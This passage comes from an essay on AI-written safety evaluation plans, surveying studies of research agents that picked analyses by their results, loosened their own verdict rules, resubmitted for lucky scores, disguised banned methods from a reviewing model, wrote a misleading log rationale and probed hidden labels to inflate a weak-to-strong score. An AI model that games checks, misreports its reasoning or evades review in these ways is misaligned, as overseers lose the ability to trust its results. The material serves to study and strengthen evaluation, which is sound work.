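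The developers of these systems let the scoring component see the test results, so they are partly responsible for the flaw. Preregistration can fix this sort of flaw, since the choice came after the results. But it shows that the systems will favour a good headline number over other evidence when they have access to both.

Someone who reads only the finished paper will rarely notice any of this. Luo and colleagues had another language model check projects for four kinds of flaw, with the flaw in question present in half of them. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code, although it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

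Luo and colleagues warn against generalising from two systems, and the models inside them are now old. In The AI Scientist v2, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the code. Newer agents are far more capable, but *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) found that they also choose analyses by their results when a request invites it. The researchers simulated 100 trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants and 18 outcomes, from earnings to psychological distress. The programme had no effect on any of them. The researchers asked an agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" that could motivate a team's next study, and told it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

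GPT-6-Luna reported a statistically significant result in 97 of the 99 trials that produced usable output. GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time. An analyst who picked the best of the 18 outcomes would find a significant result about 60% of the time if the outcomes were independent, so GPT-6-Luna must also have varied other things, such as which participants to include.

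Unlike a human analyst, an agent can be rerun from the same starting point, and Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how much the results influenced its choice of analysis. They draw smaller samples from the data and class each as favourable if the agent's original analysis looks at least as strong as it first did, or unfavourable if it looks weaker. They then run a fresh copy of the agent on each sample and count how often it picks the same analysis. GPT-6-Luna did so in 10.1% of the favourable samples and 0.31% of the unfavourable ones. These rates can also be used to correct the reported p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect. If p is the reported value, and a and b are the rates for favourable and unfavourable samples, the corrected value is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). When a and b are equal, the results did not influence the choice and p stays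 the same.

The correction brought the false alarms down to 5.1%, close to the intended 5%. But when the researchers gave the programme a real effect on employment, the corrected test detected it only 49% of the time, compared with 79% for a test they had specified beforehand. So it is better to specify the analysis in advance if anyone can.

In another experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna real survey data and a request from a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, who wanted the most compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare. The agent ran one regression on each of six welfare questions. It wrote in its log that looking beyond the first was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", then led with the question that had "the clearest negative estimate". Fresh copies of the agent produced the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable samples and 32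 of 500 unfavourable ones, which raises the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. Contrary to its log, the agent's choice depended on the results, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of why it selected a measure.

The think tank would also not have wanted this finding. When the researchers repeated the request 20 times, the agent led with the same negative result 13 times. With a client on the other side of the debate, it did so 11 times out of 20. The agent seems to have looked for a strong result more than for the one the client preferred. In a safety test, that habit could make the evaluation less lenient, because a strong result would usually be evidence of harm. A request for compelling evidence that the coding agent is safe would presumably have a different effect, but Gunsilius and colleagues did not try any request like that.

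### Plans and verdict rules that the agents wrote

Unlike the experiments on GPT-6-Luna, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) asked the agents for a plan. The study gave two agents, Claude Code and Codex, the hypothesis that more immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three teams of human researchers had already tested this hypothesis on the same data. Each agent did the task 20 times from scratch, each time writing a research design, the analysis code and a conclusion.

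Alizadeh and colleagues look separately at the design (which data, measures and statistical models to use) and the verdict (the rule that turns the estimates into a conclusion, and whether the agent follows it). In the running example, the list of harmful actions would be part of the design, and the 1% threshold would be part of the verdict.

With neutral instructions, the agents concluded that the data supported the hypothesis about as often as human teams did, in 2 of 20 runs for Claude Code and 3 of 20 for Codex, compared with 8 of 72 human teams. The agents' plans were much longer. In an earlier version of the paper, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, the median plan had 1,090 words for Claude Code, 702 for Codex and 151 for the human teams. Some of Claude Code's plans had demanding verdict rules, such as requiring at least four of six estimates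 to be negative and significant. Despite the plans' length, only 11 of Claude Code's 20 and none of Codex's contained an explicit verdict rule.

Claude Code did not keep closely to its plans either. It planned about 20 statistical models per run on average and ran 53. Researchers often add checks, so the extra models were not necessarily a problem, but they gave the agent more results to choose from when it wrote the conclusion.

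The researchers then changed the instructions in two ways. First they told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. This hardly changed the average estimates. Verdicts in favour rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance.

In one of these runs, the agent does seem to have set itself an easier test. Claude Code's tenth run under neutral instructions planned to require that four of six estimates be significant on their own, along with three of ten further checks. Its tenth run with the stated belief required only that a combined index be significant and that four of the estimates point in the right direction. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the result met this weaker rule with a p-value of 0.050 and would have failed the stricter one. However, the two runs were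 independent, and one case among 20 may only reflect the usual variation between plans.

The second change had a much larger effect. The researchers told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's verdicts in favour rose from 2 to 18 out of 20. Its estimates moved much less. The share that were negative and significant rose from 19% to 26%, which is well within the margin of error. Codex's verdicts in favour rose only from 3 to 5.

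Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to plans that left out the verdict rule. Under the new instruction, 12 of the 20 plans had no rule, compared with 9 under the neutral instructions, and at least 10 of those 12 ended in support. But missing rules cannot explain all of the change. Since 18 runs ended in support, at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have done so, compared with none of the 11 runs with a rule under the neutral instructions.

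The conclusions suggest what happened. Only two quoted the rule from the plan, compared with ten under neutral instructions. In three runs, Claude Code openly loosened its criteria. In one of these, it recognised that the answer depended on which summary it used, then chose the one that gave support over its own plan's main test. So even when Claude Code had written down a rule, the rule did little to restrain its verdict. This fits Kasy and Spiess's point that a plan binds the analyst only if somebody else judges the report by it. In the running example, the safety committee could itself compare the count of harmful runs with the threshold, so that the executing agent has no verdict to write.

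Codex's adjustment was subtler. Five of its plans or conclusions, up from one before, now accepted the hypothesis if either of two measures of immigration gave a significant result. Neither measure had an easier threshold, but the hypothesis had two chances to pass. As with the useless drug and its twenty outcomes, this makes a false alarm more likely. If the two tests are independent, the chance rises from 5% to almost 10%. A safety plan would become looser in the same way if it passed the coding agent for staying under 1% on either of two definitions of harm, though each line would look as strict as before.

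These results are limited evidence about preregistered safety tests. The agents had the data in their working folder when they wrote their plans, so a look at the data might have shaped those plans. The instruction that had the large effect also explicitly asked for a biased selection, and Alizadeh and colleagues do not interpret Claude Code's compliance as intentional manipulation. A release manager's request is likely to fall between the two changes they tried. "We think this version is safe" resembles the stated belief, which had little effect, while "Write a plan that shows this version is safe" is closer to the instruction that reversed most of the verdicts.

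Agents' responses to this kind of pressure also change quickly from one model to the next. In 2026, Asher and colleagues and Miao and colleagues studied how a prompt's wording affects agents' analyses. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the experiment by Miao and colleagues, giving agents a political persona and asking them to analyse the immigration data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents with an anti-immigration persona found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 with a pro-immigration persona found a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in line with its persona. Yet GPT-6-Luna found something significant in 97 of 99 trials of a useless programme. A developer who finds no bias under one kind of pressure has therefore learned little about how the agent responds to another.

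### When the measure stops being useful

Agents sometimes replace a poor measure without being asked. An alignment research team saw this in 2026 when it gave three research tasks to groups of four to six Claude agents. Each agent submitted multiple pieces of work, a hidden evaluation scored every submission, and a leaderboard showed the scores. Most runs lasted around 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

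One task was to give a model a backdoor (a concealed behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) that would survive later training. The official measure was too easy, and submissions reached the top score almost at once. The agents then built their own harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and eventually found a way to make the backdoor last. The team considered this by far the most successful of the three runs. It repeated the run with one agent fewer and saw much the same thing.

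The other tasks went less well. In one, the agents had to write a blog post arguing for a position the team had chosen, with a language model as the judge. They soon worked out that the judge's scores varied at random, so they kept resubmitting nearly identical versions in the hope of a lucky score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The team told them to do proper research instead, but they mostly went on pursuing the score, as their original instructions had asked. A different Claude model behaved the same way when the task was repeated. In the remaining task, the agents had to teach a model some artificial concepts. Most of their work was sound, but one agent decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and made more than ten near-duplicate submissions in a row.

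Resubmitting can raise a score because a leaderboard keeps the best result. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best of ten identical submissions will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above their true quality, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. The plan in the running example prevents this by allowing only one run per task.

According to the team, the agents in the backdoor run were free to pursue the task's real purpose because they could no longer raise their score. That seems plausible, but it also means they could adopt stricter tests without risking their top score. Someone writing a safety plan does take a risk, because each stricter threshold makes a pass less likely. The behavior of one agent working on the blog post suggests that this difference matters. After a restart with an empty memory, the agent began collecting new evidence, but it went back to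 chasing the score as soon as it lost first place.

Only one team observed these three tasks, and it repeated them only a few times. The team suspects that deciding the blog post's conclusion in advance may have encouraged the bad behaviour, since the agents could have inferred that nobody cared much about the truth. A company could give the same impression by asking for an evaluation plan for a launch it has already announced.

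### Foresight and the missing safety test

To design an evaluation plan that will produce a pass, an author must be free to choose the measures, be able to predict the results, and either want a pass or be willing to provide one. The experiments did not show all three conditions together. The AI Scientist v2 could choose its benchmarks and had a rough forecast of the results. It tended to choose easy benchmarks, but there was no evidence that it favoured a particular result. Claude Code could choose its own verdict rule and was instructed to favour one conclusion, which it nearly always reached. It did so largely through what it wrote at the end, so it did not need to predict the results.

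Foresight is the least certain of the three for safety tests. The models in Bansal and colleagues' study predicted the effects of changes to machine-learning programs. That is a different task from predicting how often a coding agent will switch off a monitor, or whether one list of harmful actions will catch this when another will not. An executing agent might have an advantage if the coding agent is the same model or a close relative, because it could base its forecast on what it would do itself. This would help only if models are good at predicting their own behaviour, and skill at forecasting benchmark scores does not establish that.

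None of these experiments had an agent set the pass threshold for a safety test. Alizadeh and colleagues come closest, since their agents wrote the rules for their own verdicts, but those verdicts were about public opinion and no release depended on them. A direct test would not be hard to set up. Researchers could take several coding agents whose rates of harmful behaviour they already know and ask AI agents to write an evaluation plan for each. Half of these agents would see results from earlier versions. The researchers could also mention a planned launch in only some of the requests. They would then calculate how often each plan passes a coding agent that ought to fail.

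If the plans were equally lenient whether or not the author had seen the earlier results, habit would be the likely cause. If they were more lenient only when the author had seen those results, it would be using them to choose an easier test. If they were more lenient when the request mentioned the launch, the wish to please would be part of the cause.

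## Plans written by people and carried out by AI

An AI that carries out an evaluation cannot pick an easy test if people have already picked the test. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divided the work this way in an August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned teams of Claude agents to train bad behaviour out of small AI models, while people decided how to measure success.

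The study gives some idea of what happens when a capable AI works hard at a test it did not write, because the agents had instructions to raise a score that people had defined. It was not a safety evaluation in the strict sense, since nobody had to decide whether a model was fit for release.

### Who decided what

The study covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score, then started again with another method.

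| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which failures to study, and on which small model | People |
| Which benchmarks to score, three to five per failure | People, after reading about 25 test items and 25 model answers from each candidate |
| The formula for the overall score | People |
| The check that a method does not damage the model's other abilities | People |
| The held-out test | People, who stored it under an account the agents could not read |
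| The training method and its data | The agents, within rules that people wrote |
| Whether a method's code obeys those rules | Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 |
| The score | A separate evaluator, which loads the trained model and runs the tests |

For each benchmark, the formula takes the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes, or (new score − old score) / (1 − old score). A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. An agent could not do well by fixing the easy benchmarks and ignoring the hard one. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%, and it would be zero if the third benchmark had not improved.

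The agents knew the names of the benchmarks and the model's starting score on each, but never saw the test items. The held-out test measured the same failure with different material. Chen and colleagues write in one passage that the agents' instructions never mentioned the held-out test, and in another that the instructions included a note about it. The discrepancy matters because an agent that expects a hidden test has more reason to look for a fix that works generally.

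Before each training run, the agent also had to write a short paper describing its method, data and settings, without results. The system froze this paper and later posted it unchanged beside the score, so the agent could not invent a better rationale afterwards. This is a form of preregistration, but it covers only what the agent will do to the model. The agent had no say in what counted as success and did not write the verdict, unlike the agents in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, which often ignored their own rules when they reached a conclusion.

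### What the agents achieved

The best method for each failure closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The lowest figure was for sycophancy and the highest was for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of its goal. The figure for deception was 82%. The top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the held-out test for all ten failures.

Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose which methods to examine further, so those scores were no longer independent evidence about the chosen methods. For a final test they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and length of conversation. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

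For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research had up to eight hours per idea to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that six human ideas on deception closed an average of 20% of the gap, compared with 85% for the agents over several runs. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

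The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because each human idea got one attempt with no feedback, while the agents made roughly 150 attempts per failure and saw the score each time. The best of 150 noisy scores will also be partly luck. Chen and colleagues accept both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The experiment also compared training methods, so it is weak evidence on whether agents would write better evaluation plans than people. Chen and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson, that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine them.

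### Cheating on a plan the agents could not change

Chen and colleagues had a model read the record of every attempt, including the agent's reasoning, and flag signs of cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Some of the 39 involved more than one type:

- In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that noise would raise the score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
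- In 10, it built training data that copied the format of a benchmark while trying to hide this from the reviewer.
- In 8, it disguised a banned plan so that the reviewer would approve it.

Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became the reported method for any failure. The monitor also checked for agents that read the held-out test or altered the scorer, but Chen and colleagues report neither type.

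The 2.4% covers only what the monitor could detect. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for later models. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### How strict the human plan was

Training a model to stop one bad habit can make it worse at other things, so the plan excluded methods that damaged general ability. The evaluator gave each trained model 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 maths problems and 200 prompts with instructions that a program could check. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

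That rule is lenient. With 200 prompts and a score near 70%, each interval extends about 6.4 points either way, so the intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are almost 13 points apart. An ordinary 5% significance test on the difference would flag a drop of about 9 points. Chen and colleagues calculate that their check does not flag drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points.

Instruction-following scores fell in all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every one of these methods passed. Maths scores also fell, by 10 points for the reward-hacking method and 5 points for the one that reduced social bias. A single small drop could be noise, but if each instruction-following score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The true chance is somewhat higher, because the ten runs used the same prompts and some used the same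 model.

The check was lenient because it had to run on every method the agents submitted, so the researchers kept the tests small enough to finish in minutes. They also treated a method as harmless until the data showed otherwise, as in the lenient 50-run plan for the coding agent. If they had instead required evidence that instruction-following had fallen by less than 5 points, they would have needed about 455 prompts for each model, even for a method with no measured drop (treating the two scores as independent).

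Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". But Anthropic writes in its summary that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities". Someone who read only the summary would mistake a pass on a lenient check for evidence that the fixes did no damage.

Agents that see whether each attempt passes a check can also use all the leeway the check allows. In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers foresaw that the easiest way to make a model look safe is to have it refuse more requests, so they added a check for needless refusals. A judge rated needless refusals from 1 to 10, and a submission failed if the lower end of its confidence interval was above 1.024.

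The submission with the highest safety score, 48.0, clearly failed, with a rating of 1.87. The best submission that passed scored 21.6, and its interval began at exactly 1.024. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a model with 72 billion parameters, the winner passed by 0.001. The human-written plan therefore ruled out a false success that would have more than doubled the score, but the winners ended up as close to the threshold as they could get.

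The study also shows how much the results depend on the choice of measures. Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains hidden instructions. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2% on a second and −12% on a third, where the negative figure means that the model got worse. The method also closed 69% of the gap on the test that the main study had held out, so a plan that used only the original benchmark and this held-out test would not have revealed the problem.

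The pass threshold also matters. On deception, one of the lowest-ranked methods with a positive benchmark score did worse in Petri than the untrained model, scoring 8.1 compared with 7.5 on a scale where 10 is the most dishonest. A plan that accepted any improvement on the benchmarks would have passed that method. The winning method did no better in Petri than a method from the middle of the leaderboard.

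Reading 25 items from each benchmark is a sensible but limited precaution. If 5% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a random sample of 25 items has a 28% chance of including none of the wrong ones.

### A score that agents learned to exploit

Wen, Qiu and colleagues were less successful at keeping agents to the purpose of the test in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). They asked nine Claude agents to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one. The task stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

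In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, two of the researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days and cost about $18,000.

The researchers had tried to make the score hard to cheat. They removed all the correct labels from the agents' workspace and had a remote service do the scoring. They balanced right and wrong answers at each level of difficulty, and took the coding answers from several different models so that writing style would not give the labels away. The agents found ways around these precautions:

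- In maths, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one.
- In coding, they worked out which answers came from the same model, and which models were right more often.
- They also ran the code to see whether it worked, so they needed no supervision from the weak model.
- They changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label.
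- They trained with many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built on it.

The researchers had not predicted any of this. When they patched the environment, the agents found new exploits. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten for hundreds of hours of work, because under a looser limit the agents used their submissions more carefully. Test data from a different source did not expose the maths and coding shortcuts, because the same patterns held in that data.

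Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets. They took two methods that the agents had found on chat data and tried them on maths and coding. The better one worked on both, and the other failed on coding. They also tested one of the top methods in Anthropic's own training system, where it gained half a point, which could easily be noise.

The August study, which shares two authors with this one, prevented some of these forms of cheating. Its agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they couldn't change predictions one at a time. But they could still resubmit in the hope of a lucky score, and this became the most common form of cheating. People can evidently write a stricter plan after seeing agents beat the last one, but a company about to release a coding agent has to notice the exploit first and may not get a second attempt.

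### The developer's staff as authors

Most of the people who wrote these plans worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. The main August experiments used small open models from other developers, so the writers had little reason to go easy on those models, though they may have hoped to show that automated research works. One side experiment trained an early version of Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8.

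The conflict of interest is stronger in the running example, where the engineer who writes the plan may own shares in the company or have promised a launch date. She can weaken the plan in the same ways as an AI author. Having an employee carry out the plan instead of an AI agent removes any bias from the agent's similarity to the system under test, but the company still has an interest in the result.

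Employees who want a strict test may also be in a weak position. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told reporters they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties.

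But leaving the developer's staff out entirely would weaken the plan. They know where earlier versions misbehaved, which tasks resemble real use and which log entries matter. An outsider without that knowledge might write a plan that seems strict but doesn't check for the particular way the coding agent tends to misbehave.

Outsiders could write the plan after questioning the company's staff, or the staff could draft it and outsiders could approve it before the first run. Approval takes less of the outsiders' time and makes more use of what the staff know, but an approver sees only the plan and has to notice what the author left out. Requiring the company to submit the results of all its pilot runs with the plan would help, since these would show whether the coding agent misbehaves mainly in the long jobs that the plan omits.

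### Approval before the test

American drug regulation has had a procedure of this kind for decades. Under the Special Protocol Assessment of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a company can submit the design of a trial before starting it, including the number of patients, the outcomes and the analysis. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days and can ask for changes. Once both sides agree in writing, the FDA normally stands by the design. It can withdraw from the agreement if the company departs from the protocol, or if a substantial scientific issue about the drug's safety or effectiveness emerges after the trial has begun. The agreement does not guarantee approval, which still depends on how the drug performs.

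This is close to the arrangement in Kasy and Spiess's model, with the FDA as the decision-maker. The company knows that the regulator will not raise its standard after seeing a good result, and the regulator can object to a weak comparison or a wide margin while there is still time to change it.

A measure that everyone has agreed on can still be invalid. In 2013 the FDA withdrew its agreement with the drug company Amarin over a trial of a purified fish oil. The trial had met its agreed target of lowering triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, but by then trials of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks. An approved plan for the coding agent would also need a way to withdraw approval, for example if someone discovered during the test that the agent could hide its actions from the logs.

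Copying the procedure for AI would be difficult for two reasons. First, drug companies have a strong reason to seek the FDA's agreement because it can keep a drug off the market, and no American agency has the same power over AI models. Second, a 45-day review adds little to a drug trial that takes months or years, but the 300 runs in the running example might take an afternoon, and the company could have a new version of the agent before the reviewer replied. To avoid this delay, a reviewer could approve a standing plan that covers every version until something important changes, and keep the choice of tasks secret until each test begins.

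### Embedded evaluators in 2026

No regulator has taken on this role for AI, but the largest developers have agreed to admit outside evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would do the same. Later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

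Whether these evaluators can write criteria or only observe depends on the company and the evaluator. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, evaluation criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve their reports. OpenAI says the company and the assessor should agree on scope and access before testing, and the assessor should then control the findings. An evaluator who fully controls the findings can still reach a lenient result if the agreed scope leaves out the long programming jobs.

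On 15 October Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had moved into its offices. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, except to a few categories of information, such as customer data. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can tell the public if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

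OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November and gives each the access OpenAI considers necessary for that organisation's assessment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

One of the four, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use" and that the company would be able to detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. It is unclear who chose these claims. They are also only the start of an evaluation plan. For the subversion claim, somebody still has to decide what counts as an attempt, how many logs to read and how many attempts would disprove it. Apollo will describe its methods in its reports, which is different from registering them beforehand.

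Outside evaluators have interests of their own. The companies choose who evaluates them, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that depends on the next contract has a reason to avoid writing a plan that the client's model would fail. Even if every evaluator is honest, some will write stricter plans than others, and a company that knows which are lenient can pick the most lenient of five evaluators, just as an author can pick the most favorable of five measures.

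None of the reported terms lets an evaluator send back the company's own evaluation plan before a test, or makes a release depend on a plan the evaluator wrote. METR's staff could presumably read Anthropic's plans and criticise them in public, which gives the company some reason to write better ones. In a June 2026 essay, summarised in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei proposed a stronger system, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Besides ruling on the model, the agency would need to rule on the plan, or require the third party to register one, before it could rely on the result.

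## Plans written by a second AI model

A second AI model could review the plan for the coding agent in minutes, at almost no cost, while the Food and Drug Administration allows itself 45 days to review the plan for a drug trial. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model reviewed another's programs, which added between 12 and 25 cents and about 30 to 75 seconds per task.

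A second model may also have about as much expertise in the work as the executing agent. It can assess whether 300 runs support a claim about 1% of runs, and it may be able to identify how coding agents evade monitors. Many outside reviewers would have only one of these skills.

If the second model writes the plan, the executing agent can no longer choose measures that it expects the coding agent to meet. But to be independent, the second model should not make mistakes on the same cases as the executing agent, and it should have no reason of its own to favor a pass. A rival developer's model might have no stake in the launch but still copy the same weak definition of harm from the same published evaluations as the executing agent.

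### What the two models share

A company can choose from roughly four kinds of second model, which differ in how much they share with the executing agent. They may share its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its training data, the methods used to reward it during training, the context it works in, and its owner.

| Plan author | Weights | Training data | Reward methods | Context | Owner |
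|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session of the executing agent's model | Same | Same | Same | Separate, if the company withholds earlier files and notes | Same |
| Another model from the same developer | Different, though one may be a later version of the other | Mostly the same | Mostly the same | Separate | Same |
| Model from another developer | Different | Much of the same public text | Similar in kind, different in detail | Separate | Different |
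| Model trained on deliberately different data | Different | As little overlap as possible | Depends on the developer | Separate | Depends on who trains it |

A fresh session is a new conversation with the same model. The executing agent's pilot runs are not in its context, so the model cannot use them to pick the tasks on which the coding agent behaves well. The company loses this benefit if it includes the pilot results with its request.

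Training the second model on different data would do the most to make its plan independent of the first model's. A model that had never read a published AI evaluation could not copy the usual sample sizes, but it would also lack much of the knowledge that makes a second model useful. None of the experiments below tested such a model.

The developer's name is only a rough guide to what two models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

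All four kinds of author also receive the same request. If the release manager asks a rival's model for "the evaluation plan for Friday's launch", that model has the same reason to write a plan that pleases the manager as the executing agent would have had.

### The chance that both miss a flaw

Suppose the plan author leaves a given flaw in the plan with probability q, and the executing agent overlooks it with the same probability. The flaw might be that the list of harmful actions omits switching off a monitor. The chance that neither of them catches it is

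q² + r·q(1 − q),

where r is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the chance if the misses are independent. The second is their covariance, which measures how far the misses coincide beyond chance. With q = 0.2, both miss the flaw 4% of the time if r = 0 and 12% of the time if r = 0.5. If r = 1, the figure is 20%, so the second party adds nothing.

This assumes that the executing agent reports any flaw it notices. An agent whose goal is for the coding agent to pass might not report flaws, and then a low correlation would not help.

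The plan author and the executing agent will rarely have the same miss rate. If their rates are q₁ and q₂, and r is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a flaw is q₁q₂ + r√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)). If each misses 20% of flaws and r is 0.5, 12% go uncaught. The result is the same if the plan author misses 50% but r is only 0.1. A company choosing a second model may therefore do as well with a much weaker one if its misses are less correlated with the executing agent's.

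Some correlation will remain even between two parties with nothing in common, because some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose one flaw in five is hard, and each party misses 80% of the hard flaws and 5% of the easy ones, or 20% overall. If their misses are otherwise independent, 13% of the flaws are missed by both, which corresponds to r = 0.56.

When misses are rare, even a slight correlation can account for most of the chance that both parties miss the same flaw. If each party misses one flaw in a thousand and r is 0.01, both miss about 11 flaws in a million, compared with 1 in a million if their misses were independent. Butler and Finelli argued in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at the low failure rates life-critical software requires.

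### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system uses the majority output. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and did not discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

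The programs were very reliable individually, and 23 of them succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the 127 expected if failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and programs from different universities shared faults. For example, several students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. They cautioned that their result came from one small program and did not mean that N-version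 programming never works.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

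Using agents from different companies did not prevent this. Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once. Among pairs of these 21, 87 of the 158 from different agent products failed on exactly the same inputs (r = 1), as did 34 of the 52 from the same product. Most of the shared failures came from one geometry step, finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead found the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

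Ron and colleagues still recommend combining programs. A majority vote of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One very bad program exaggerates this improvement, since it accounts for about 218 of the 387. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. About 68% of the groups of three never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but could not remove a mistake that two of the three shared.

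*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing the kinds of author in the table. Twelve models solved 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers calculated how much a majority vote would improve reliability if failures were independent, then measured how much of that improvement the vote delivered.

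| Three programs combined | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 27% |
| From different models | 44% |
| With the same style of prompt | 41% |
| With different styles of prompt | 44% |

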